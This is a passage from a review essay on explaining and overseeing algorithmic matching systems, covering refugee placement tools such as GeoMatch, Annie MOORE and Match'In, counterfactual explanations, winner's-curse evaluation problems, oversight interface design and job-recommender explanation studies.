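For A, the answer would be that B has to go to Y and expected employment falls by 0.25. From this contrastive explanation, the officer also learns how much the override would reduce expected employment. The system has to repeat the calculation after every change because these reductions don't always add up. Moving A to X lowers expected employment by 0.25, and so does moving B to Y, but the total reduction is still 0.25 because both moves are part of the same swap.

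*CE-MRS* (2024) takes this approach to explaining plans for teams of robots. A human operator specifies an alternative plan, called a foil, and the system explains why the foil is worse or cannot work. A foil cannot work if, for example, it gives a robot a task that the robot lacks the abilities for. Similarly, a refugee placement can fail because the town has no dialysis unit for someone who needs one. It matters to an overseer what rules out a placement, because they may be able to get an exception to a quota but cannot provide a dialysis unit.

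*Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022), a survey of ways to explain collective decisions, describes work by Georgara and colleagues on explaining why people were assigned to particular teams or tasks. It also describes a study by Suryanarayana and colleagues of explanations that compared the winning candidate with the one a participant liked best. These explanations increased satisfaction and acceptance most when the winner was the participant's least preferred option. That is encouraging for anyone who has to justify an unwelcome match, but it doesn't show that the explanations helped people spot wrong decisions.

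Stable matchings are easier to explain because nobody has to compare totals for the whole group. A matching is stable if no person and place would both prefer each other to what they have. If person A wanted place X and did not get it, X must have filled its slots with people who had higher priority there.

### What would have to change

*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) defines the question a counterfactual explanation answers for optimisation problems in general: given a best solution with one property, which changes to the problem would make a solution with another property the best one? For A, the officer might ask what would have to change for the optimiser to recommend X. Any one of the following changes would make X at least as good as Y for A.

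| What changes | Now | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| A's score at X | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| A's score at Y | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B's score at X | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| B's score at Y | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Slots at X | 1 | 2 |

Each of the four score changes produces an exact tie, so the optimiser could still return either assignment. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024) calls a counterfactual weak if at least one best solution has the desired property and strong if all of them do. Raising A's score at X to 0.85 is a weak counterfactual, and raising it to 0.86 is a strong one. An interface that displays "A would go to X if…" needs to use a strong counterfactual.

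The table also shows that the recommendation would be wrong if a single score were off by more than 0.25 in the unfavourable direction. An error that large may seem unlikely, but the two assignments would already tie if all four scores were off by 0.0625 in the same direction. An officer who examines one score at a time could therefore find nothing alarming, even when the recommended assignment is little more likely to be the better one than the alternative.

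These calculations are easy for two people but can become very hard for large problems, especially when capacities and other constraints may change. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) extends the method to problems with whole-number decisions, where both the scores and the constraints can vary. For everyday placement work, re-solving with a named alternative is probably better, because it is an ordinary run of the optimiser and answers the question of an officer who has a particular canton in mind.

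### Revealing other people's data

An honest answer to "why not X?" depends on B, so explaining A's match can disclose something about B. Removing B's name doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the agency tells A's family that A's chance would be 0.10 higher at X but that total employment would fall by 0.25. The family can work out that somebody else's chance is 0.35 higher at X than at Y. If only one other family arrived that week, A's family can tell who that person is.

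*Why didn't you allocate this task to them?* (2020) studies a similar problem in teams. When a team member proposes a different division of tasks, the system uses a simulated negotiation to explain why the others would not accept it, while revealing as little as possible about their costs. In an experiment, the researchers compared this explanation with a vacuous one, which stated only that the others would refuse and that the team would perform poorly, and a verbose one, which listed every teammate's costs. Matching agencies also have to choose how much to disclose, from almost nothing to everything.

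A placement officer may already have access to both files, so an explanation for the officer mainly has to avoid showing more than the task requires. Disclosing personal information is a bigger problem when the officer passes the explanation on to a family or a host. Shadow prices help in a large pool, because a price that depends on hundreds of people reveals little about any one of them. They give no protection when the price depends on a single competitor.

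Simulated competitors also raise privacy questions. Ahani and colleagues build their simulations from cases that arrived in the previous six months, so a screen that listed the "future arrivals" competing with A for a slot would show real people's ages, nationalities and family sizes.

### Equally good assignments

Sometimes there is no reason why one person went to X and another to Y. The Swiss model uses only seven inputs, so two single men of the same age, nationality and language who arrive in the same month may have identical scores in all 26 cantons. If one goes to Zurich and the other to Jura, swapping them leaves the total score unchanged, so the assignment is arbitrary and any explanation that gives a reason for it is made up.

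An interface should therefore tell the officer about ties and near-ties. These are also the cases where officers can act on their own knowledge with the least loss of predicted employment. If one of the two men has a cousin in Zurich, the officer can swap them without lowering predicted employment, and re-solving the match with that override would show no loss.

### Arrivals that have not happened yet

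Bansak and Paulson (2020), in *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing*, describe the minimum-discord rule, which GeoMatch used in Switzerland to allow for later arrivals. When A arrives, the system:

1. draws a random set of future arrivals from past cases;
2. finds the best assignment of A and those arrivals to the remaining slots, and notes where A goes;
3. repeats this several times, with ten repetitions in most of the paper's tests;
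4. recommends the place where A went most often.

The rule is named for its aim of minimising the chance of disagreeing with a planner who knew the future. On American data from 2016, it reached 95 per cent of the predicted employment that such a planner could have achieved, compared with 81 per cent for a greedy rule.

Bansak and Paulson consider the rule easy to explain, and an officer can at least understand that in six of ten simulated futures the best plan sent A to Y. But the officer might mistake "six out of ten" for A's chance of finding work in Y. The count also leaves out how much better one location is than another, as they acknowledge. Suppose Y is better by 0.01 in six of the futures and X is better by 0.10 in the other four. The rule recommends Y, although X is better by 0.034 on average. Ahani and colleagues' price method would favour X here, because it averages the cost of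 using a slot across the simulations. The two methods performed similarly on the American data, so this difference may rarely matter for the total, but it can matter to an officer deciding whether to override a particular recommendation.

A contrastive explanation is also less definite under this rule, because B may never arrive and so may not lose the slot at X. The system can show the officer only how often somebody in the simulations needed the slot and how much they gained from it. When the count is close, another set of random draws could reverse the recommendation.

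Most of the 5 per cent loss came from changes in who was arriving. When Bansak and Paulson shuffled the arrival dates so that the mix of cases stayed steady, the rule reached 99.5 per cent. Officers who know that flights from one country have stopped could help, because they know the system is holding slots for people who will not come. They can act on this only if the interface shows which kinds of arrivals the system predicts.

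Sometimes the optimiser also has to account for workload. When it maximised employment in the same American data, each place was idle about 18 per cent of the time and had an average backlog of more than 15 cases the rest of the time. Bansak and Paulson proposed a second rule that counts waiting time against a match. With one setting, it reduced waiting by 88 per cent and employment by only 2 per cent. An explanation of a match under this rule would also have to mention the queue at each place, since A might go to Y only because the office in X is busy.

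### Scores that are too high because the optimiser chose them

So far, the explanations have taken the scores as given. But an optimiser favours high scores, and some scores are high because of errors. Suppose A's true chance of work is 0.40 in two places, and each score is equally likely to be 0.10 too high or 0.10 too low. At least one of the scores will be 0.50 in three cases out of four, so a system that picks the higher score will show 0.45 on average, although A's chance is still 0.40. With 26 cantons to choose from, the highest score would almost always be 0.50. This effect is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. Capacity constraints limit the optimiser's choice but don't remove the problem.

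Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) argue in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that the winner's curse undermines published estimates of what matching can achieve. Most of these estimates are model-based, meaning that researchers use predicted outcomes to judge an assignment that the optimiser chose for its high predictions. The paper's simulation covered 43 American locations. Some people and some places did better than others, but no person was better suited to one place than another, so with every place filled, no assignment could raise expected employment. They trained prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees and had an optimiser place 1,000 more. The estimated gain under the standard evaluation was around 60 per cent, although the true gain was zero. Published estimates of the gain for real refugees ranged from 22 to 75 per cent.

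Evaluating the assignment with a second model, trained on different data, may not help. Prediction models are usually regularised, which keeps them from following every quirk in the data. Suppose nearly all past refugees went to one town, and the educated ones did well. The data cannot show whether education helps everywhere or only in that town, so a regularised model may attribute part of the benefit to education in general and part to being educated in that particular town. The optimiser then sends educated people to the town for an advantage that doesn't exist. A second model will probably divide the benefit in the same way and confirm the mistake.

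The simulation by Bastani and colleagues shows that the usual method can produce a large estimated gain when there is no real gain. They state that this does not prove real matching systems ineffective. Before publishing their criticism, they shared it with the GeoMatch researchers, who responded with new estimates.

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, estimated the gains with inverse probability weighting, which does not rely on predicted outcomes. This method includes only refugees whom officers happened to send to the place the algorithm would have chosen, gives more weight to those who had been unlikely to go there, and compares their actual employment with the average. For the original 2018 assignments, it gave a gain of 14.2 percentage points, compared with the model-based estimate of 13.2. Across ten variations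 of the data, assignment method and weighting, the weighted estimates ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points. The model-based estimates were sometimes higher than the weighted ones and sometimes lower, and the researchers concluded that the winner's curse had not driven the 2018 results.

This answers an important part of the criticism, because every estimate was positive and Bastani and colleagues themselves recommend the new method when past placements were close to random. But few refugees had gone where the algorithm would have sent them, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval around the 14.2 points runs from −0.4 to 28.8, so the true gain could be half the model-based figure. Four of the ten intervals include zero. The ten results also come from overlapping groups of refugees at one agency, so they are not independent. Matching probably raises employment in these data, but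 the size of any exaggeration remains unknown.

The two teams also differ on what regularisation does. Bansak and colleagues suggest that it made their models underestimate differences between places, so the best matches may have been better than predicted. Bastani and colleagues show that it can create differences that don't exist. Both can happen, and an agency cannot tell from the type of model which effect is stronger in its own data. The Swiss trial doesn't settle the matter either. Bansak and colleagues report that the realised gain was about half what the 2018 study had predicted, but the trial had nationality quotas and other restrictions that the earlier calculation lacked.

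This evidence concerns average gains, but an overseer's screen shows a score for one person. A model can be right on average and still be far too optimistic about that person. An agency should therefore check its scores against outcomes for recommended matches only, because a model that is accurate across all past placements may overestimate outcomes for the ones the optimiser picks. It should also be careful with screens that rank the alternatives, because an officer who scans 26 cantons for a higher score than the recommendation's will, like the optimiser, tend to pick scores that are too high by chance.

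### When a match does worse than the old policy

Even if matching raises average employment, fewer refugees in a particular group may find work than would have under the previous policy. Lee, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes*. They show that an optimiser makes the best possible choice if each score equals the person's true chance of finding work. But no amount of data can establish this for individuals without further assumptions, so predictions that are good on average don't rule out harm.

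Their remedy starts with past groups whose placements and outcomes are known. Suppose the old policy sent A to X and B to Y, and only A found a job. An assignment that keeps A at X cannot do worse, because A keeps the job and B had none to lose. In general, an assignment is harmless if everyone who found work under the old policy stays where they were. The method has three steps:

1. For each past group, an algorithm finds the smallest changes to the scores that make the optimiser keep those people in place. For A and B, the changes must add up to 0.25, for example by raising A's score at X from 0.60 to 0.85.
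2. A machine learning model studies many past groups and learns what kinds of changes were needed.
3. The model adjusts the scores of a new group before the optimiser assigns places.

The guarantee covers only the past groups. For a new group, nobody knows who would have found work under the old policy, so the model can only make harm less likely. In simulations with synthetic refugee data, the adjusted scores led to fewer harmful assignments than the original ones. The harmlessness condition is also stricter than it needs to be, because it rules out sending A to Y and B to X, which might have produced two jobs.

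Lee and colleagues measure harm for the group, and a family in A's position may judge that harm differently. An officer can truthfully say that more people are predicted to find work under this matching, but not that the system placed A where A would do best.

The remedy also makes the match harder to explain. After the adjustment, A's score at X might be 0.85, although the original model still predicts 0.60. The higher number is meant to steer the optimiser, and an officer who read it as a forecast would overestimate A's chances. A system that adjusts its scores this way should therefore show the original prediction next to the adjusted score and label both.

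## Interfaces that have been built and what their users asked for

Most published accounts of oversight interfaces for matching come from the people who built them or from interviews with a few users. These accounts are good evidence of what the interfaces show and what users want, but they rarely measure whether overseers make better decisions.

### Annie MOORE

Before HIAS had matching software, its staff met the other American resettlement agencies every week to choose cases from a shared pool. They then worked out, one case at a time, which of HIAS's local partners, called affiliates, could receive each family. Ahani and colleagues describe how Annie MOORE, as it stood in July 2020, supported this second task.

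Staff first load the cases and choose which support requirements the optimiser must meet for language, nationality, single parents and large families. The results screen shows each affiliate, the support it offers, its capacity, and the families the optimiser has placed there. Each family has a tile with its language, nationality and other details. The top of the screen shows the number of refugees expected to find work across all affiliates.

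A staff member who doubts a placement can:

1. drag the family's tile to another affiliate and watch its score and the overall total change;
2. look for a warning, because the tile turns red if the affiliate lacks something the family needs, and pointing at an exclamation mark brings up a list of what is missing;
3. click a lock icon to fix the family in place;
4. press a button to reoptimise, which leaves locked families where they are and redistributes the rest over the remaining capacity.

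The tool also keeps linked cases together, such as those of adult siblings.

The red warning deals with a common problem. Placements made by hand in 2017 broke a support requirement 38 times, in about 12 per cent of cases, and 26 of those breaches concerned language. When Ahani and colleagues ran the optimiser without the requirements, its placements broke them for about a quarter of refugees. A setting on the first screen can therefore affect more families than all the changes staff make afterwards.

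Annie MOORE mainly explains a placement by letting staff change it and see the effect. The paper doesn't describe a list of reasons for a score. In the example of A and B, an officer who dragged A to X and left B there would see the total rise by 0.10, but X would be one person over capacity. The officer would see the loss of 0.25 only after locking A at X and reoptimising, which would move B to Y.

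The total at the top of the screen may also discourage good overrides. The optimiser has already found the highest total that the constraints allow, so an override that respects them cannot raise it. Suppose A's brother does have a job to offer in X, and A's true chance of work there is 0.95. Moving A would raise expected employment from 1.05 to 1.15, but the screen would show a fall to 0.80, because A's score at X would still be 0.60. The officer would see the gain only if the interface let them replace the 0.60 with a better estimate.

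Some scores look more precise than they are. In the paper's models, only the seven affiliates with at least 200 past refugees have their own estimates, and the other 13 share one. If an officer moved a family between two of those 13, from a small town with a large employer to a small town without one, the family's score would stay the same. The officer might conclude that the two towns suit the family equally well, when there is too little data to tell them apart.

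Ahani and colleagues estimate that Annie MOORE could have raised employment in 2017 by 22 to 38 per cent, but the estimate compares the optimiser's placements with the real ones and leaves out any changes staff might have made. They also report that the tool lets staff give more attention to difficult cases, such as families with severe medical conditions. They don't report how often staff moved a family or whether the moves helped.

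### Match'In

Asylum seekers in Germany cannot choose where they live during the regular procedure. Quotas distribute them among the federal states and then among municipalities, and officials have little systematic information about what a person needs or what a town can offer. The universities of Hildesheim and Erlangen-Nuremberg developed Match'In to provide this information. According to the project site, the first phase ran from 2021 to 2025 and tested the system on adults travelling alone, with more than 20 municipalities in Hesse, Lower Saxony, North Rhine-Westphalia and Rhineland-Palatinate.

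In *Algorithm helps to improve allocation of asylum seekers to municipalities* (2024), the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) describes how staff and software divide the work. Each municipality fills in a profile, and advisers in reception centres ask asylum seekers about their needs and skills. The software compares the two and ranks the municipalities for each person. Staff at the state's allocation authority then make the decision.

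Match'In doesn't predict outcomes. The project describes it in *When Algorithms Support Rather Than Decide* as a case-based recommendation system. In case-based reasoning, a system usually stores past problems with their solutions, finds the one most similar to a new problem, and reuses its solution. Sauer, Wenzel and colleagues (2024), in the conference paper *Match'In*, explain how they adapted this method. Their stored cases are profiles of municipalities, and the software works in three steps:

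1. It uses 64 rules to turn a person's answers into a description of their ideal municipality. If someone has difficulty climbing stairs, for example, a rule can set barrier-free housing to 100, the highest value.
2. It compares this ideal with the profile of each real municipality.
3. It ranks the municipalities by similarity.

The name "case-based" could mislead officials into expecting to see similar refugees and how they fared. A high rank in Match'In means that a town's profile is close to the ideal, not that earlier arrivals did well there.

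The main categories, such as work, education and housing, start with the same weight, and a person can double the weight of the one that matters most to them. Each special protection need has its own weight between 6 and 10, and these weights are added together, so a pregnant woman travelling alone gets credit for both needs. Some people are left out of the matching, such as those with a legal right to join close family in a particular municipality.

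Sauer and colleagues rejected neural networks because they wanted to be able to trace every recommendation and find hidden bias. They argue that explanations can then also be generated automatically, since each step is a written rule, a comparison or a weight. In an invented example, someone cares only about barrier-free housing, with a weight of 8, and sports clubs, with a weight of 2. Town P matches their ideal by 90 per cent on housing and 20 per cent on clubs, while Town Q matches it by 50 per cent on housing and 100 per cent on clubs. P's score is (8 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.20) / 10 = 0.76, and Q's is 0.60. The explanation would be that P ranks higher because its lead of 0.32 on housing is larger than Q's lead of 0.16 on clubs.

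This is a complete contrastive explanation of the ranking, and it is far simpler than the one for A and B because nobody else's scores affect it. But if five people all fit P best and P has room for two, the rankings alone don't settle who should go there, so the officials have to make the choice that an optimiser would have made.

An exact account of the calculation also does not show that the weights are right. The project set them with the help of refugees, municipalities and specialists. An official can see that travelling alone as a woman has a weight of 8 and may disagree with it. The project would need to follow people after they arrive to find out whether a different weight would lead to better placements.

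The scores also need some explanation. Bendel and Müller (2024), presenting interim results in *Match'In*, reported that scores for the five municipalities in Hesse ranged from about 24 to 51 per cent. An official could mistake 51 per cent for the chance of a successful placement, which it does not measure.

#### What the pilot reported about caseworkers

The project published its results in *Match'In* (Bendel, Euler and colleagues, 2025). FAU's summary, *"Match'In" Pilot Project* (2025), reports that allocation staff received broader information about both sides and could use their discretion more systematically. It also reports that local authorities and asylum seekers could more easily see why a placement had happened, and that some sceptics of a technical solution came to accept it.

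These findings are encouraging, particularly because many officials previously had little information beyond a quota. But the findings come from the team that built the system, and they don't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of having more information. Staff might have used the questionnaire answers equally well without any ranking.

The pilot was also small. By 10 September 2024, Hesse had entered 109 people and made 40 final placements, and Rhineland-Palatinate had entered 123 and made 38. Bendel and Müller did not claim the results were representative, because the participants were similar in age, gender and marital status and the municipalities were specially selected. Their figures don't include how often officials chose the top-ranked municipality.

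The main practical complaint was the work involved. Match'In needs answers on about 60 criteria, compared with seven in the Swiss model, and someone has to collect them. Rhineland-Palatinate created two posts for the pilot. Match'In's summary of the second phase, which runs until 2027, describes an app in which asylum seekers would enter their own details to reduce social workers' workload. The team is also extending the system to families. Explanations will then have to show whose needs decided the ranking, since the best town for a child with a disability may be a poor one for a parent looking for work.

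### What recruiters, candidates and hiring managers wanted

Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023), in *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, interviewed two recruiters, two job candidates and two hiring managers. The model they used, trained on data from the Chinese job site Zhaopin, scored each match once for the candidate and once for the company. It combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.50.

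Each participant saw three kinds of explanation: a graph linking the candidate to the vacancy through related jobs and people, a text that ChatGPT had written from the graph, and a bar chart of the factors that mattered most.

Candidates preferred a short text that let them judge a vacancy quickly, with facts such as salary and location at the top. Recruiters also preferred text but disagreed about how long it should be. One was happy with a long text because "It's nice to have things to talk about" when persuading a candidate or a company. The hiring managers found the text hard to follow and preferred a simplified graph. None of the participants found the bar chart very useful, partly because it listed other vacancies and candidates they didn't know.

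A candidate who knew a lot about AI chose the text, and the hiring managers, who had no strong background in AI, chose the graph. Schellingerhout and colleagues had expected people with knowledge of AI to prefer the graph, and they suggest that experience with charts matters more than knowledge of AI. Each group had only two people, so personal taste could also explain the choices.

The recruiters' requests show a conflict between defending a match and checking it. To persuade a company to interview a candidate, a recruiter needs the candidate's good points, and a longer text supplies more of them. Recognising a bad match requires knowing what counts against the candidate, such as a missing licence or a two-hour commute. A language model can easily turn one strong connection in the graph into three persuasive paragraphs, which give the recruiter more to say to the company but no more evidence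 that the match is good.

The recruiters also wanted to check matches. They asked to see possible deal-breakers first and to read the CV and the vacancy themselves. They said they would not trust the model blindly, though a sensible explanation would move a match to the top of their list. One hiring manager said that if the model performed well enough, they would use the graph only as a quick check. Users would probably miss plausible mistakes if, as another participant in that group observed, people question a model only when its recommendation surprises them.

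Schellingerhout and colleagues deliberately picked examples that looked sensible, so that participants would judge the presentation and not the quality of the model. The study therefore cannot show which explanation would have helped participants find a bad match. The researchers also noticed that some participants could name the most important factors without understanding how these fitted together, so they added a question to their interview guide asking participants to put the explanation into their own words.

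An interface could keep the two purposes apart by showing unmet requirements, the original documents and the next-best candidates while the recruiter is deciding, and offering the talking points only once the recruiter has approved the match. The same problem arises when one explanation serves people in different positions. The Dutch government's algorithm register describes Matchplace, a municipal job-matching tool whose explanations are meant for both employment consultants and jobseekers. A jobseeker may mainly want to know whether a vacancy is worth applying for, while the consultant also has to notice if the tool keeps suggesting unsuitable work.

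### Oversight as a job

Overseers may review recommendations for hours at a time, so an interface also affects how tiring or pointless the work feels. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) examined this in four workshops with 12 people who had graded student work in psychology or computer science. The participants oversaw an AI grader, not a matching system, but like placement officers, they were checking decisions that people in their role used to make themselves.

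Participants received 82 printed answers with the points a language model had awarded. They had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer and comparing their marks with the model's. They later judged this approach inefficient, and many found the task frustrating or boring.

The people checking the AI's grading suggested it would be better to concentrate on unusual answers, zero or full marks, and students who had narrowly failed. Their feelings influenced what they looked for. One person checked answers with full marks and felt bad about taking points away. Another looked for students whom the AI had failed unfairly and had a better experience. Looking only for unfair fails is humane, but it leaves mistakes in the students' favour uncorrected. A placement officer could similarly check only the families assigned to an unpopular canton.

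The groups then designed interfaces on paper, adding filters, progress bars, confidence scores and reminders to take breaks. Some wanted to discuss results with the AI as if it were a colleague, and one group gave it the form of a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like system may meet a social need but also make people rely on it too much.

To organise these ideas, they used SMART, a model from work design, the study of how tasks and responsibilities affect workers. It has five parts, from which they derived 12 considerations for interfaces:

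- **Stimulating** work draws on different skills and has a worthwhile purpose.
- **Mastery** requires an understanding of the system and one's own role, as well as feedback on results.
- **Autonomous** workers have some choice over when and how they check the system.
- **Relational** features concern colleagues, the people affected, and the AI itself.
- **Tolerable** work avoids overload and conflicting duties.

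Feedback is much harder to provide in matching than in grading, where a second examiner can confirm a wrong mark the same afternoon.

Another of their ideas is also hard to transfer. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade, because it tempted them to regrade everything, and kept only a button for finishing the task. In refugee placement, a recommendation would then take effect unless an officer objected. The officer would have more time for doubtful cases, but the system would decide the rest alone, so Article 14 would call for stronger oversight.

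Faas and colleagues are more hopeful than Sterz and colleagues that design can improve an overseer's intentions, because people who find their work meaningful may do it more carefully. This is plausible, but the prototypes existed only on paper, so the workshops could not test whether using them would keep overseers motivated or help them catch more errors.

### One case or the whole system

Participants in both co-design studies wanted to see more than one decision at a time. Recruiters asked for a list of the best matches for a vacancy, and the graders wanted statistics such as the distribution of points. A dashboard, which summarises many cases on one screen, can reveal faults that a screen for a single case cannot, but it also hides some faults.

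| Fault | Screen for one case | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| The register has the wrong native language for A | The officer can spot it if the screen shows the inputs and another document contradicts them | One wrong entry disappears among hundreds |
| A's brother has a job to offer in X | The officer can add what the system doesn't know | Nothing appears, because the fact is not in the data |
| An update makes the system stop sending single parents to one canton | Each recommendation may look reasonable | The number of single parents placed there drops to zero |
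| Scores are too high for the matches the optimiser picks | The officer has nothing to compare a score of 0.50 with | Actual employment falls short of the predictions once results arrive |

In Match'In's interim results for Rhineland-Palatinate, scores for rural districts ranged from about 27 to 39 per cent and scores for cities from about 34 to 67 per cent. Cities may suit the people being matched better, since they tend to have more counselling centres and language courses. But the questionnaire might also give too much credit for services that cities are likely to have. An official reading one case at a time could easily miss this pattern, because each ranking with a city at the top would come with a sensible explanation.

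Averages can also hide errors. If scores are 0.10 too high for women and 0.10 too low for men, and the system places equal numbers of each, the overall average will be correct. Breaking the results down by group would reveal the error, but small programmes soon have too few cases in each group. Hesse's 40 placements come to eight per municipality, which is too few to tell a poor scoring rule from bad luck.

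Annie MOORE's results screen falls between the two kinds. It shows all the current cases and their combined total, so staff can see how a change affects the group. But the total is based on predictions, so it would look just as good if the model were wrong. To check the model, staff would also need a record of past scores and actual employment.

Article 14(4) covers both levels, since overseers must be able to watch for anomalies and to override a particular output. A dashboard could connect the two by letting an officer click on an odd figure and open the cases behind it. Some of the graders also wanted to start with the cases where the AI was least confident. This is a sensible use of limited time, but a model can be confident and wrong, as might happen if A's native language were entered incorrectly. The review should therefore also include a few randomly chosen cases.

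Whoever monitors the dashboard also needs the authority to act on what it shows. An officer can correct A's placement with an override, but overriding case by case is a poor remedy for a model whose scores are wrong for all single parents. In Match'In, the project team could change a rule or a weight. In Annie MOORE, the developers might have to retrain the model, and someone at HIAS would need the authority to stop using its scores for single parents until then.

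## Experiments in which people carry out matching tasks

Interviews record what people want from an explanation, but researchers have to give people a matching task and score the results to find out whether explanations improve their decisions. Two experiments did this. In one, people used explanations to choose between job matches. In the other, software made some of the matches and left the rest to people, who did not have to review the software's matches.

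### Job matches with real and random explanations

Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2024), in *Creating Healthy Friction*, tested the three kinds of explanation from their earlier interviews: text, bar charts and graphs. They recruited ten job candidates, ten recruiters and ten company representatives, partly through the recruitment agency Randstad. All but one took part by video call, sharing their screens and thinking aloud.

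Each participant saw five recommendations in random order. Candidates looked for the best vacancy for an imaginary jobseeker, company representatives looked for the best candidate for a vacancy, and recruiters looked for the best match between a vacancy and several candidates. Everyone did the task twice with the same list, once with the model's real explanations and once with randomised ones, and the order varied between participants. After each round, participants rated the system from 1 to 10 on transparency (whether the explanation showed why the model had made the recommendation), usefulness and trust.

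The researchers had again trained the model on data from Zhaopin, and they scored the choices against Zhaopin's records. These records show how far a candidate and an employer got: no contact, a look at the other's details, an introduction, or a match. The option that had got furthest counted as correct.

| Average of all 30 participants | Random explanations | Real explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (0 to 3) | 1.33 | 1.03 |
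| Time to decide (seconds) | 366 | 330 |
| Transparency (1 to 10) | 7.12 | 7.43 |
| Usefulness (1 to 10) | 6.65 | 7.02 |
| Trust (1 to 10) | 6.36 | 6.65 |

People liked the real explanations slightly more, but correctness was slightly lower with them in all three groups (1.40 against 1.80 among recruiters). None of these differences was statistically significant in any group.

Only seven people changed their choice between rounds, so the whole difference in correctness comes from them. The averages correspond to totals of 40 points with random explanations and 31 with real ones. Changing a choice could shift a person's score by up to three points, so three people could account for the entire nine-point gap. The results show no sign of the improvement that the researchers had predicted from real explanations, but they don't show that real explanations make people choose worse.

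### From attention weights to reasons

The model was a graph neural network, which learns from a network of connected facts. The researchers turned the Zhaopin data into a network with about 280,000 nodes, such as people, vacancies, skills and industries. For each candidate and vacancy, they collected paths that joined the two. One path might run from the candidate to a skill, then to another person with that skill, then to a job that person had held.

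When the model scored a match, it gave each node and link an attention weight between 0 and 1, indicating how important that item was to the score. The researchers turned these weights into explanations in three ways:

- The graph showed the three paths with the highest weights, with thicker lines for more important links.
- The bar chart showed the sum of the weights leading into each node.
- ChatGPT wrote the text from the data behind the graph.

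The random explanations kept the facts but replaced the weights with random ones. For example, if the real explanation gave a candidate's accounting experience a weight of 0.90, the random version might still mention it but give it a weight of 0.25. In the graph, a thick line would become thin, and in the text, "very important" might become "somewhat important". Most people didn't notice changes like this. Recruiters and candidates relied mainly on the text, and three participants never looked at the charts or graphs.

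Participants also read their own reasons into the explanations. Recruiters and company representatives most often chose a candidate whose work experience resembled the vacancy. Work experience had the highest weight in the real explanation and a below-average weight in the random one, but participants described it as the model's main factor in both cases. They thought experience should matter most and assumed that the model also gave it the most weight.

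The weights were easy to misread because they show how strongly a fact counted, but not whether it counted for or against the candidate. A missing qualification that nearly ruled somebody out could have a weight of 0.90, just like an excellent reference. Some participants also mistook the five options for the model's top five, so they took every fact as a point in the candidate's favour. When a fact that seemed irrelevant had a high weight, they were puzzled and did not realise that it might count against the match.

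Many people used the text as a summary of the candidate and the vacancy, then weighed the facts themselves. This is a sensible way to choose a candidate, but a recruiter who does this learns little about the model and is unlikely to notice when it relies on the wrong things.

### Healthy friction

Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev concluded that explanations should support a decision instead of persuading people that the model is right. They want explanations to create "healthy friction", meaning enough resistance to make people reconsider their first judgement without pushing them to agree with the model.

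In the experiment, the real explanations caused more friction than the random ones. The real weights were often very uneven, with one path above 0.90, so they sometimes clearly contradicted a participant's view. The random weights were more even, so participants could nearly always find support for what they already thought. But friction did not necessarily help. One participant switched to a wrong candidate because the graph had thicker lines for that candidate. The researchers want to avoid this kind of persuasion, but they did not test an interface designed to produce healthy friction.

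Their proposed interface would list the strongest arguments for and against each match and tie each argument to a passage in the CV or vacancy. For example, it might highlight a vacancy's requirement for two years of experience and the line in the CV that meets it. The interface would also separate hard requirements from preferences and let users choose which factors to examine. In *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems*, a later account of the project, Schellingerhout (2024) calls persuasion "futile" because people apply their own expertise anyway. He adds that the "correct" answers in recruitment data often come from human recruiters, so a user who disagrees with the model may be right.

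Participants clearly misread arguments against a match as arguments for it, which is a good reason to show drawbacks. It is still unknown whether a list of drawbacks would lead recruiters to reject more bad matches. Recruiters might skim the list as quickly as they skimmed the text. In a separate online study, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often spent little time on the explanations they received.

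The researchers had also expected people to want an explanation of why one option ranked above another, but found no general demand for one. Participants compared the options themselves, and some already felt overwhelmed by the information. This is a reason not to put a contrastive explanation on every screen. But the task had no capacity constraints, so all the relevant facts were in the CVs and vacancies. A recommendation like A's, which depends on B, would still need a contrastive explanation.

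### How much the job-matching experiment can show

Both versions of the explanation contained the same facts, so comparing them tests whether the model's weights helped people. The experiment had no round without explanations, so it cannot show whether having an explanation is better than having none. The random version may itself have been useful.

The sample was also small. The researchers tested each group of ten separately and used a test meant for two independent sets of people, even though the same people took part in both rounds. By a rough calculation, such a test would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the three-point correctness scale. A smaller improvement could still matter to an agency that fills thousands of jobs.

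Showing people the same list twice made any difference in decision times even harder to detect. In the second round, many people just confirmed their earlier choice, and some said they didn't need to read the explanations again. The researchers therefore compared decision times in the first round alone. They again found no significant difference, but this comparison had only about five people per condition in each group.

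Three other features of the design affect what the scores mean:

- **Role play.** Some candidates found it hard to choose a job for an invented person. This matters less for recruiters, who make choices on behalf of others every day.
- **A weak model.** The model scored 0.606 on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is a perfect order. When a model is wrong, an accurate explanation of its reasoning can lead people to the wrong answer. The researchers also removed explanations of noticeably low quality, so participants saw few of the cases where an overseer is most needed.
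- **Debatable answers.** A record of "no contact" might mean that the employer never saw the CV. A recruiter who chose that candidate would get a low score for what could have been an excellent match.

The correctness figures are therefore weak evidence in either direction. The observation that people read their own reasons into explanations is stronger evidence, because the researchers watched participants do this and heard them describe it. It also helps explain why randomising the weights made so little difference.

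### Later experiments in recruitment

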